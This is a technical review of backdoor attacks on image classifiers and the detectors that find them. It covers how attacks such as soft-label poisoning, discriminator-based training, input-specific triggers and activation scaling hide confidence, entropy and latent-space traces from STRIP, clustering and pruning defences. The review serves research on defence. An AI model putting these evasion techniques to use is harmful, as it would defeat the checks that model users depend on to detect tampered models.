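# Backdoor attacks designed to hide their confidence, entropy and latent-space traces

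## Backdoors and the traces that detectors look for

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and labels them as the target class. The model then learns the rule during ordinary training.

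Accuracy tests on clean data do not reveal such a backdoor, so many detectors look for one of two side effects. A backdoored model usually classifies a triggered input with abnormally high confidence, and its internal representation of that input is separate from those of clean inputs in the same class. Since 2019, attackers have tried to remove these traces, and defenders have revised their detectors in response.

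### Patch triggers and blended triggers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack with small patches in *BadNets*. Their trigger for the MNIST handwritten digits was one bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom-right corner, where the original images are always dark. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the attacker's label, and retrained the network. They tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit using the single pixel. The error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In a second experiment, they put a sticker-sized patch on street signs, and the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note on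 it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A patch replaces a few pixels completely. A blended trigger changes every pixel a little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a whole second image T, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each photograph x:

x' = (1 − a)x + aT

The blend ratio a lies between 0 and 1 and sets the opacity of the trigger. At a = 0.2, each pixel is four-fifths photograph and one-fifth cartoon. Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They inserted 115 training images with the cartoon at a = 0.02, too faint for a person to notice easily. At test time they raised the ratio to 0.2, and the model identified 83% of the triggered faces as the target person.

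### Who controls the training

The two papers assume attackers with very different powers. Gu and colleagues consider a training-controlled attack, in which a user outsources training to a dishonest provider. That provider may poison the data, change the learning rate or even set the network's weights by hand, and in some of the MNIST runs the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the network converged. The attack of Chen and colleagues is poison-only, meaning the attacker can only add a small number of samples to somebody else's dataset, without knowing the model's architecture or the rest of the data.

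To evade a detector, an attacker who controls training can add a term to the loss function that directly penalises whatever the detector measures. A poison-only attacker has to get the same effect indirectly, by choosing which samples to alter, how strongly, and with what labels. The patch trigger works in either setting, and later researchers routinely use BadNets-style patches in poison-only attacks.

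Two figures measure how well an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It should stay close to that of a model without a backdoor, or the user will reject the backdoored model.

Neither figure requires the model to be confident, but early attackers wanted confident predictions. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85, because a face-recognition lock would reject a low-confidence match. In their simplest attack, where the trigger was one face photograph with a little noise added, the poisoned model gave triggered inputs a confidence of almost 1.0.

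### Prediction entropy and STRIP

Prediction entropy measures how spread out the model's class probabilities are. If the model gives class i the probability p_i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a model with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. The entropy is H = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂(0.01/9), or about 0.11 bits. If the leading class gets only 0.40, with 0.60 spread evenly over the rest, the entropy is about 2.87 bits. The maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, when all ten classes are equally likely. The predicted class is the same in the first two cases, so they count equally toward ASR.

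Low entropy alone does not give a triggered input away, since a good classifier is also very sure of many clean images. What Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploited is that the certainty of a triggered input survives when the rest of the image changes. They illustrate this with a handwritten 8. Blended with other digits, a clean 8 yields all sorts of predictions. The same 8 with a small square in the corner, blended with the same digits, yields the target class, 7, every time. Their detector turns this into a procedure:

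1. Blend the incoming input with N clean images, drawn at random from a held-out set. The main experiments used N = 100.
2. Run the model on each of the N blended images and record the class probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average the N values.
4. Choose a false rejection rate, meaning the share of clean inputs that the detector may wrongly flag. Having run the first three steps on clean inputs in advance, fit a normal distribution to their average entropies and take the matching percentile as the threshold. For a false rejection rate of 1%, this is the 1st percentile.
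5. Flag the input if its average entropy does not exceed the threshold.

The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that stay above the threshold and so pass as clean. A defender can set the threshold without any triggered inputs, but measuring the false acceptance rate requires knowing the trigger.

Gao and colleagues tested a small opaque trigger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a false rejection rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28 bits. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered inputs was below one hundred-millionth of a bit, so none passed. None passed with a larger trigger either, or on traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. With the square trigger on MNIST, however, 1.85% of triggered inputs passed at a false rejection rate of 1%. The paper's claim that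 false acceptance stays below 1% therefore holds for the reported average, 0.46%, but not for every setting.

Some of those misses are harmless. Gao and colleagues looked at ten triggered CIFAR-10 images that had slipped past the detector on a shallow network, and in six of them the trigger had failed to produce the target class. Detection was better on deeper networks. With eight layers instead of two, false acceptance for the MNIST square trigger fell to zero at the same false rejection rate. The researchers suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more strongly. If so, STRIP detects stronger backdoors more easily.

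STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities and a few clean images, so it suits a user who bought a model and never saw its training data. But it assumes that the trigger works on inputs of any class and still works when the input is blended with clean images. Gao and colleagues' threat model excludes triggers that work only on chosen classes. They also tried one attack tailored to STRIP, which was the first of the entropy-manipulation tests.

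The assumption about blending looks safe for an opaque patch but less safe for a faint trigger, because mixing a triggered image half and half with a clean one also halves the trigger's opacity. Chen and colleagues had already measured the effect of lower opacity. With 115 poisoned samples and a random-noise trigger at a = 0.2 in training, ASR was 97% at a test ratio of 0.5, 54% at 0.2 and under 2% at 0.1. Gao and colleagues tested a Hello Kitty trigger at 30% opacity and separated all triggered inputs from clean ones, but the margin was small. The lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0024, whereas with the opaque patch the two values had differed by a factor of millions.

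### Searching the latent representations

The other family of detectors uses a classifier's internal activations rather than its output probabilities. A neural network classifier first turns an image into a vector of activations, called the image's latent representation, and its last layer then computes the prediction from that vector. Gu and colleagues had noticed that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their street-sign networks became active only when the trigger was present. If this happens generally, the latent representations of poisoned and clean samples with the same label should form distinguishable groups, a property called latent separability.

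To use latent-space traces, a defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the representations of all samples that share a label, searches them for a second group, deletes the samples in that group and retrains the model. The defender needs the training set and access to the model's internals, neither of which STRIP requires.

Activation Clustering separates poisoned samples from clean ones by clustering a model's activations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned model uses different features to give clean and poisoned samples the same label. It identifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it finds the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, reduced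 their dimensions with independent component analysis, and split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k cluster centres. In their experiments on digits, street signs and film reviews, poisoned samples fell into a different cluster from clean ones more than 99% of the time.

The trouble is that k-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, poison or no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split means anything. One test that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose is to retrain without the suspect cluster and see how the new model classifies it, since poisoned stop signs should revert to being stop signs. A cheaper one is size: clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, whereas poison forms a small cluster. They also propose the silhouette score, a general measure of how well two groups separate. For each sample,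 let d_in be its mean distance to the other members of its own group and d_out its mean distance to the members of the other group. Then

s = (d_out − d_in) / max(d_in, d_out)

and the score of the whole set is the average. A value near 1 means tight groups far apart, a value near 0 means overlap, and a negative value means that the sample sits closer to the other group than to its own. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender should treat the smaller cluster as poison.

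That threshold is unreliable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored higher. The triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so there was no poisoning that could have created a cluster. Still, a clean class can evidently split into two groups on its own. Faint triggers cause the opposite problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

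Spectral Signatures looks for a direction instead of a cluster. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that training rewards a network for amplifying the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label so well. The amplified signal pulls the mean of the poisoned representations away from that of the clean ones. For each label, the defender subtracts the mean representation h̄ from every sample's representation h_j and uses singular value decomposition to find v, the direction along which the class varies most. The defender then scores each sample by its squared projection onto that direction, ((h_j − h̄)·v)², and deletes the samples with the highest scores. Tran, Li and Madry note that cruder statistics, such as the vector's length or its correlation with a random direction, do not suffice. Their guarantee holds only if the two means are far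 apart relative to the spread within each group.

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) refines this approach by using robust statistics to estimate the clean data's mean and spread, so that a minority of outliers cannot easily distort the estimates. SPECTRE and SCAn, a statistical test from the same year, were both reported to achieve near-perfect detection with very few false alarms, even for small amounts of poison.

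Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for the trigger itself. For each class, it computes the smallest change that would push all inputs into that class, and it flags a class if that change is unusually small. It requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, and it is less effective against large triggers.

### One cause, two traces

From 2018 to 2021 there was a good argument for expecting both traces in any effective backdoor. The last layer gives each class k a score w_k·h + b_k, where h is the latent representation, w_k a vector of weights and b_k a constant. Suppose, as a simplification, that h is the sum of a part s from the image's ordinary content and a part d from the trigger. A triggered stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so s favours "stop". To change the answer, d must outweigh s, and because the trigger has to work on any image,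 it must do so even for the clearest stop sign in the dataset.

Blending the image with others changes s, but if d is large enough to outweigh every s, the model still predicts the target class and the entropy stays low. Every poisoned training sample carries d and no clean sample of the target class does, so the poisoned samples shift together along d. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures detect this shift.

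*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for separation. One is this dominance of the trigger. The other is that the network learns the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task. It can then fit the poisoned samples without using their ordinary content, and nothing in training pushes it to represent them like real members of the target class. In that case, the groups could separate even if the trigger were not especially strong. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations are heuristic.

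Either trace can occur without the other, even though they share a cause. The class probabilities depend only on differences between the scores, and with ten classes these differences involve at most nine directions in the latent space. The ResNet-20 network in the experiments of Qi and colleagues has a 64-dimensional latent space, so a representation can move in at least 55 dimensions without changing the prediction. Poisoned samples could lie far from clean ones in those dimensions while the model remained quite unsure about them. Conversely, a triggered input could land in the middle of the target class, where it could not be detected by clustering, and still hold its position under blending.

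Qi and colleagues also ran the detectors on the two original attacks, in poison-only form, with 150 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10. The patch attack reached an ASR of 99.9%, and the blended attack, at a = 0.2, reached 89.0%. The table gives the elimination rate (the share of poisoned samples a defence removes) and the sacrifice rate (the share of clean samples it also removes). For STRIP as an input filter, the rates refer to test inputs.

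| Detector | Patch: elimination | Patch: sacrifice | Blended: elimination | Blended: sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 100.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 4.2% | 53.8% | 4.4% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 0.2% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| STRIP, cleaning the training set | 100.0% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| STRIP, filtering test inputs | 100.0% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

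Every detector catches the patch. Qi and colleagues computed silhouette scores using the true division into poisoned and clean samples instead of k-means clusters. The patch scored 0.47 and the blended trigger 0.26, the lowest of the six established attacks they tried. Even so, SPECTRE removed nearly all of the blended poison, and retraining on the remaining data cut the attack success rate to 5.7%.

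The weak results of the other latent-space detectors partly reflect their settings. Activation Clustering deleted only clusters smaller than 35% of a class. It deleted nothing against the blended trigger, so no cluster can have been that small. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 samples, it removed 85.3% of them. Spectral Signatures deleted a fixed number of samples from every class, so it was bound to lose some clean data. SPECTRE deleted samples only from the class it found most suspicious, which limits the loss of clean data but removes no poison if it picks the wrong class. This may be what happened on GTSRB, where it removed all of the patch poison and none of the blended poison. The near-perfect detection credited to SPECTRE by 2021 was therefore less general than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest.

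STRIP's failure on the blended trigger is harder to attribute to its settings, since Qi and colleagues let it discard about 10% of clean data and it still found only about one poisoned sample in six. It probably missed the rest because it mixes each input with another image, which removes much of the opacity of a trigger that is already faint at a = 0.2. The poisoned samples were still easy to find in the latent space. The blended attack cannot have been designed to evade STRIP, because Chen, Liu and colleagues published it two years before STRIP existed.

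## First attempts to remove the entropy gap, 2019 to 2020

### The STRIP team attacks its own detector

STRIP uses only the model's predictions on blended images. An attacker could therefore leave the trigger's effect on intact images alone and train the model to be unsure about blends. Gao and colleagues tried this against their own detector, on CIFAR-10, with an eight-layer network and a large trigger. They built the poisoned data in two steps:

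1. Add the trigger to 600 training images and label them all as the target class, as in an ordinary attack.
2. Blend each of the 600 with ten randomly chosen training images, give every blend a random label, and add the blends to the training set.

The second step produces 6,000 extra samples. The network cannot predict their random labels, so it minimises its average loss by assigning equal probability to all ten classes. It therefore learns to output the target class when the trigger appears on an intact image, but to spread its probability across the classes when the trigger appears in a blend.

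The manipulation barely weakened the backdoor. ASR was 99.95%, compared with 100% for an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 88.27% without a backdoor to 87.34% with the ordinary backdoor and 86.61% with the manipulated one. Gao and colleagues give no false acceptance rate for this model, but they found similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered inputs, which makes the two hard to separate with a threshold.

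Gao and colleagues replied that the clean and triggered distributions now overlapped, but at abnormally high entropy. In a model with an ordinary backdoor and this trigger, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 1.11 bits and a standard deviation of 0.31. In the manipulated model, every clean input had an entropy above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. Apparently the network had learned to produce nearly uniform predictions for any blended image, with or without the trigger. The clean entropies also no longer followed a normal distribution, and the same thing happened on GTSRB. They concluded that a defender could discover the manipulation by examining clean inputs alone.

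STRIP needs no reference model, and a defender could recognise abnormally high entropy without one. Typical clean entropy varies by task, from about 0.19 bits on MNIST to 0.53 on GTSRB and 1 on CIFAR-10, so no single value is normal. The maximum, however, depends only on the number of classes, and 3.0 bits out of a possible 3.32 means the model is guessing almost at random on every blend. That is enough to raise suspicion about the model, but the defender must judge how high is too high, because Gao and colleagues give no rule.

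The shape of the distribution is weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues inferred from histograms of a handful of models that clean entropies are normally distributed. On MNIST, the fitted curve fails in the tail. At a false rejection rate of 0.05%, it puts the threshold below zero, but entropy can't be negative. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, extended STRIP to text and audio and set the threshold by sorting the clean entropies instead of fitting a curve. With 2,000 clean inputs and a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest value. This method works for a distribution of any shape, so it doesn't reveal when the shape is unusual.

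Either check catches an attacker only if the attack changes the entropies of clean inputs. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) avoided such a change on MNIST by editing the model's weights directly and penalising any shift in the mean or spread of the entropies. This kept the entropies of both clean and triggered inputs close to the original distribution.

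### Weak backdoors and unsure backdoors

The entropy gap can also shrink without the attacker trying to reduce it. Gao, Kim and colleagues ran their detector on a backdoored traffic-sign model published by the Neural Cleanse researchers. The backdoor had an ASR of 97.44%, and 7.30% of triggered inputs went undetected at a false rejection rate of 3%. No triggered inputs had gone undetected on the team's own image models, all of which had an ASR of 100%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, and some of the misses were harmless because the trigger had no effect on about 2.6% of inputs. Even so, the result fits the team's view that stronger attacks are easier to detect.

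They doubted that attackers would take advantage of this. They argued that an attacker who accepts a lower ASR might as well use a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads normally trained models and requires no tampering with data or weights. Some later attackers did so anyway. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses deliberately weakened backdoors that make the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlap under STRIP.

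Attack success rate (ASR) does not depend on the model's confidence, so a backdoor could succeed on nearly every attempt even if the model's confidence is always low. This possibility is missing from the argument, which treats the strength of a backdoor as one quantity.

### Soft labels for poisoned samples

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, built such a backdoor by changing nothing except the labels of the poisoned samples. An ordinary label gives the target class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. They replaced it with a soft label, which spreads probability over all the classes. Let Y_t be the ordinary label written as a list of N numbers, with a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, and let ε be the confidence that the attacker wants. The soft label is

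Y_d = Y_t × (εN − 1)/(N − 1) + (1 − ε)/(N − 1)

where the last term is added to every entry. With ten classes and ε = 0.4, the multiplier is (4 − 1)/9, or one third, and the added term is 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The target class gets 0.333 + 0.067 = 0.4, and each of the other nine gets 0.067. At ε = 1 the formula returns the ordinary label, and at ε = 0.1 all ten classes are equal.

The attack is poison-only. Ali and colleagues assume an attacker who typically controls less than 2% of the training data and does not know the defence's settings.

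Ali and colleagues were motivated by how they saw backdoors develop during training. They inserted a three-neuron layer before the classification layer so that they could plot every sample in three dimensions. With ordinary labels, the poisoned samples moved further from the clean ones and from the class boundaries with each epoch (pass through the training data). Ali and colleagues think this distance causes both the high confidence and the trigger's resistance to blending. With ε = 0.4, the poisoned samples stayed among the clean ones.

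The cause is the gradients, which determine how training changes the network. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the score of class k is p_k − y_k, the model's probability minus the label's. Early in training, the model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. An ordinary label then produces a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the target class, while a soft label with ε = 0.4 produces 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The gradients for the other classes also shrink by a factor of three.

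The difference grows later in training. With an ordinary label, the gradient keeps increasing the target's lead over the other scores, because the model's probability would reach 1 only if that lead were infinite. The gradient from a soft label falls to zero once the model's probabilities match it. For ε = 0.4 this happens when the target's score leads each of the others by ln(0.4/0.067), or about 1.8, and any further lead produces a gradient that reduces it. A ten-class prediction with a confidence of 0.99 needs a lead of about 6.8. A small lead keeps the trigger's contribution to the representation small, and it makes the prediction easy to change by blending in another image.

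The following table shows what the network must do at different values of ε, along with the attack success that Ali and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 with 600 poisoned images.

| Confidence ε | Label of each other class | Target's lead when the model fits the label | Entropy of the label | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | no limit | 0 bits | above 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.033 | 3.0 | 1.83 bits | above 90% |
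| 0.4 | 0.067 | 1.8 | 2.87 bits | above 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.8 | 3.26 bits | low |

ASR exceeds 90% for every ε above 0.3, so the attacker can give up most of the confidence with little loss of success. At 0.2 the attack breaks down. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the small gradients, but the target's narrow lead probably matters too. Even a network that fits these labels well puts the target only 0.8 ahead, and the ordinary content of an image can easily overturn that lead.

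The three-neuron plots are weaker evidence about latent-space detectors. In a layer that narrow, the network can hardly change a sample's representation without changing its prediction, so samples with uncertain predictions must lie near class boundaries. An ordinary latent space has extra dimensions in which poisoned samples could still be separate from clean ones. Ali and colleagues judged the plots by eye and did not test the attack against Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures.

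### Results against four defences

Ali and colleagues tested their attack against STRIP using the STRIP team's published code and network. They report an ASR of 99%, and high false acceptance rates when ε is small. In one example, the target class was "dog" and STRIP's entropy threshold, computed from clean inputs, was 0.699. With ordinary labels, the model classified most blends of a triggered image as dogs, so the entropy was low and STRIP detected the image. With ε = 0.4, the predictions varied across blends, which raised the entropy enough for the image to pass.

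The STRIP team's defence against its own entropy attack would probably not help here. That attack trained the model to guess on blended images in general, which is why it changed the entropy of clean inputs. Soft labels apply only to images that carry the trigger, so there is no obvious reason for clean entropies to change. A detector that also flags high entropy might catch triggered inputs, because a label with ε = 0.4 has an entropy of 2.87 bits, well above the usual clean average on CIFAR-10. STRIP flags only low entropy, and Ali and colleagues did not test a detector that flags both extremes. The low confidence also rules out some targets, such as a face-recognition lock that rejects any match below 0.85.

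Soft labels had mixed results against Gradient-Shaping, a defence that Hong and colleagues proposed in 2020. It limits the size of each gradient during training and adds random noise, so that a few unusual samples cannot have much influence. Soft labels should stay under the limit because their gradients are already small. With a simple fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, soft labels reached an ASR of 63%, compared with 10 to 20% for ordinary poisoned labels, although success fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch. On a convolutional network, ordinary labels did better, which Ali and colleagues attribute to noise masking small gradients more easily than large ones. The strongest noise setting stopped the attack when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but ASR rose to 85.9% when 3% was poisoned. The defence also lowered clean accuracy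 from 91.1% to 86.1% at one noise level and to 81.3% at another.

Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), from Kolouri and colleagues, tests whole models instead of inputs. The defender trains many clean and backdoored models, then optimises a few artificial images together with a detector that estimates the probability of a backdoor from a model's outputs on those images. Ali and colleagues trained one version with a single pattern and one with ten, using 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, then tested both on ten new backdoored models. Of the two models with ordinary labels, the ten-pattern version detected both and the single-pattern version detected one. Of the eight with soft labels, the ten-pattern version detected one, with a probability of only 0.57, and the single-pattern version detected none. The drop is large, but eight models is a small sample, and the detectors were not very reliable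 to begin with, as they classified 90% and 70% of their own training models correctly.

Soft labels alone do not defeat Februus, a defence by Doan and colleagues. Februus computes a heatmap of the image regions that most influence the prediction, masks the strongest region, and fills the gap with a generative network before the model classifies the image again. A backdoor trained with soft labels produces less confident predictions, but they still depend on the trigger, so the heatmap still highlights it.

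Ali and colleagues therefore designed a variant with two triggers. On Fashion-MNIST, they trained the model to predict "sneaker" for trigger Z₁, "trouser" for a smaller trigger Z₂, and "sneaker" when both are present. The attacker stamps both on the image. Z₂ alone would produce "trouser", so the "sneaker" prediction must come mainly from Z₁, which the heatmap highlights. When Februus removes Z₁, Z₂ remains and the model predicts "trouser". They report an ASR of 91.2% against Februus, and the evasion worked best at ε = 0.4 and 0.7. However, the attacker has to accept either of two wrong classes, and Ali and colleagues report the success rates for the two classes added together, which is a looser standard than success for one chosen class.

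### Healing the network during training

Their own defence, HaS-Nets ("heal and select"), relies on something that soft labels do not hide. A backdoor is a shortcut, and networks learn it faster than the real task. It is also inconsistent with clean data, so further training on clean data tends to erase it. The defender needs a small set of trusted samples, called the healing set, and repeats the following steps throughout training:

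1. Train for one epoch on the currently selected samples, then record the loss l₁ of every training sample.
2. Train on the healing set, then record every sample's loss again as l₂.
3. Compute the change r = l₂ − l₁. For a clean sample, healing should lower the loss. For a poisoned one, it should raise it. The trust index is −r, smoothed by giving the newest value a weight of 0.3 and the previous average 0.7.
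4. Use the samples whose r is below the mean in the next round. Permanently delete those whose r exceeds 0.6 times the mean plus 0.4 times the maximum. Samples in between sit out the round but stay in the dataset.

The middle category protects unusual clean samples from permanent deletion. For every ε that Ali and colleagues tried, this rule gave lower ASRs than a simpler one that deletes everything above a single threshold.

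HaS-Nets reduced ASR from over 90% to under 15% on two image datasets, a set of consumer complaints and a set of urban sound recordings, with a slight loss of clean accuracy. The value of ε made no significant difference. For a trigger made of faint random noise, ASR fell from above 90% to below 12%. HaS-Nets did worse on film reviews, where ASR fell only from about 80% to 60%. Ali and colleagues point out that with two classes a failed attack would still score about 50%. That is true only if they count inputs that already belong to the target class, which the usual definition of ASR excludes. If they counted the same way elsewhere, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten classes, so a result under 15% would mean the backdoor was almost gone.

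In their most extreme test, they put the trigger on every CIFAR-10 training image and labelled them all "horse". HaS-Nets still resisted the backdoor. After 30 rounds, 4,876 of the 50,000 images remained. A separate clean model classified 91.9% of these as horses, so the selection had kept mostly correctly labelled images. The network could not learn the other nine classes from images labelled "horse", so it must have learned them almost entirely from the healing set.

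The main drawback of HaS-Nets is that it needs a healing set of data that the defender knows to be clean. For CIFAR-10 this set had 8,000 images, 16% of the size of the training set, and smaller healing sets gave lower accuracy and higher ASR. The defender must also control training, so the buyer of a finished model, for whom STRIP was designed, cannot use HaS-Nets. None of the attacks in the evaluation tried to keep the trust index of poisoned samples high, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

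### Who can submit a soft label?

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, call the soft-label attack inapplicable in most cases, because most tasks record a label as the name or number of a single class. A training program that expects "7" cannot accept a list of ten probabilities. Even in a dataset that accepts such lists, 600 samples with a label of 0.4 would be easy to find, without any detector, among tens of thousands with a label of 1.

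Ordinary training can also use soft labels, through a technique called label smoothing that discourages overconfident predictions. It replaces a label y with (1 − α)y + α/N, where N is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. Ali and colleagues' formula is equivalent to label smoothing with α = (1 − ε)N/(N − 1), so ε = 0.4 with ten classes corresponds to α = 0.67. But a program that smooths labels starts from single-class labels and applies the same α to every sample, so someone who only contributes data cannot have the poisoned samples alone heavily smoothed.

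Ali and colleagues had in mind a company that trains on data collected from unreliable sources. The attack fits this scenario poorly because an outside contributor usually cannot assign soft labels, though an attacker who runs the training can. Peng and colleagues suggest that a contributor could approximate a soft label by submitting copies of the same triggered image with different ordinary labels.

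## Attackers who control training, 2019 to 2022

An attacker who controls training can use soft labels, but has stronger options, such as adding a penalty to the loss function for the traces that detectors measure. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers used this control to hide the latent-space trace, then the entropy trace, then both. They also proved that some backdoors can evade every efficient test of the model.

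### Training against a discriminator

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained the classifier against a second network, the discriminator. They divide the classifier f into the layers H, which turn an input into its latent representation, and the layers after H, which turn the representation into a prediction. The discriminator D receives H(x) and estimates whether x carries the trigger. The correct answer, B(x), is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one, and D's training lowers its cross-entropy loss L_D. Meanwhile, the classifier's training lowers

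L(f(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with y set to the target class for triggered inputs. The second has a minus sign, so the total falls when the discriminator makes more mistakes. The constant λ, between 10 and 50 in the experiments, weights the second term. As the discriminator learns new differences between the two groups, the classifier's training reduces them, so the attacker doesn't need to know which statistic the defender will compute.

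Tan and Shokri describe the aim as giving triggered and clean inputs the same distribution of latent representations. Triggered inputs can at best match the clean inputs of the target class, not clean inputs as a whole. The prediction depends only on the representation, so triggered inputs need representations that the network classifies as the target class, and most clean inputs don't have these. Matching the target class is enough to evade Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, because they only compare samples that share a label.

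Tan and Shokri trained DenseNet and VGG models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger was a white 4×4 square on 5% of the training images. They first trained each model with an ordinary backdoor, then continued training it with the discriminator.

Against the ordinary backdoor, Spectral Signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned samples, and a model retrained on the remaining data had an ASR of at most 1.5%. With the discriminator, it left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned samples, and ASR after retraining was between 89.9% and 97.3%. The detector did worse than random deletion in three of the four settings and only slightly better in the fourth. On CIFAR-10 it deleted 46.5% of the target class, so random deletion would have left 53.5% of the poisoned samples. The detector left 63.0% with one network and 46.9% with the other. On GTSRB it deleted 69% of the target class but still left more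 than half of the poisoned samples, so it must have removed clean samples at a higher rate than poisoned ones.

For Activation Clustering, Tan and Shokri report the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters exactly match the true division into clean and poisoned samples and about 0 when the split is random. The index was at least 0.979 for the ordinary backdoor but ranged from 0.0006 to 0.642 with the discriminator, so evasion was nearly complete in one setting and partial in another. Even when the defender always deleted the cluster with more poison, the attack success rate after retraining was at least 74.3%.

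These tests assume that the defender screens the dataset with the attacker's model and then trains a new one. This is odd, because a defender who has the data and can train a network could screen the data with their own network. In the baseline figures, ordinary training on the same data separates examples with the square from clean ones almost perfectly. The attack is more worrying for someone who receives a finished model and has to rely on its representations.

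Such a buyer might try pruning, which removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean inputs and inputs with a reconstructed trigger. Tan and Shokri tested this defence using the exact trigger. On VGG with CIFAR-10, pruning removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing would score 10%. Evading pruning took 1,000 epochs of training against the discriminator, compared with 30 for the dataset filters. Even against the ordinary backdoor, pruning failed in two of the four settings.

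They also built a version designed only to evade pruning. It scales down the activations of the neurons that carry the backdoor, by a factor of 100,000 in one network, while training preserves their effect on the output. The differences in activation become tiny, so pruning removes useful neurons first. As pruning continued, clean accuracy collapsed and the attack success rate rose.

### A different trigger for every image

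Tan and Shokri did not test their attack against STRIP, and hiding the latent-space trace need not affect that defense. Their trigger is the same white square on every image, so it could still dominate the prediction after STRIP blends the input with other images. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) instead varied the trigger from image to image. They trained a generator g to produce a pattern for each image and a second network to produce a mask, which determines where and how strongly the pattern replaces the original pixels.

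The generator alone would not be enough, because the classifier might learn to respond to any pattern in the generator's style. Nguyen and Tran therefore trained generator and classifier together, using each training image in one of three ways:

- With probability 0.1, the image receives its own trigger and the target label.
- With probability 0.1, it receives the trigger of a different, randomly chosen image and keeps its true label. This is cross-trigger training.
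- Otherwise, it stays clean and keeps its true label.

They added a diversity loss, which compares two images x₁ and x₂ with their patterns:

L_div = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖

The loss is large when different images get similar patterns. On CIFAR-10, the finished model had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and an ASR of 99.32%, and it correctly classified 88.16% of images that carried another image's trigger. Its accuracy on such images was 95.25% on MNIST and 96.80% on GTSRB, with an ASR above 99% on both.

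Cross-trigger training explains the effect on STRIP, because it teaches the classifier to output the target class only when the pattern fits the rest of the image. STRIP blends the triggered image with other images, so the pattern no longer fits and the backdoor doesn't activate. The predictions then vary from blend to blend, which raises the entropy. Nguyen and Tran plot similar entropy ranges for the backdoored model and a clean model, but they give no false acceptance rate. Their training did not include blends, so the higher entropy is a side effect of tying the trigger to its image. The STRIP team's own entropy attack did train on randomly labelled blends, which raised the entropy of clean inputs as well.

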